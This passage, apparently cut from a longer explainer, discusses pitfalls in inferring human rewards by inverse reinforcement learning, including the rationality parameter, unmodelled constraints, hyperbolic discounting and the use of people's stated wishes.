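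Assuming the wrong sensitivity β for a Boltzmann-rational person is harmless. It changes only the scale of the inferred reward, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves the person's behavior unchanged. Leaving out something that affects the person's choices is worse. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. For example, if drivers avoid a road because it is closed, a model that doesn't include the closure will infer that they dislike the road.

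Knowing how the person plans may not be enough either. Standard models assume that a person discounts each further step by the same factor, but people often discount hyperbolically, steeply over the near future and much less over the distant future. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such agents generally reveals too little about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

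Other evidence can help. If the person who always switches says they wish they could stop, habit becomes a more likely explanation than preference. But using that statement also requires a model of how what people say relates to what they want.
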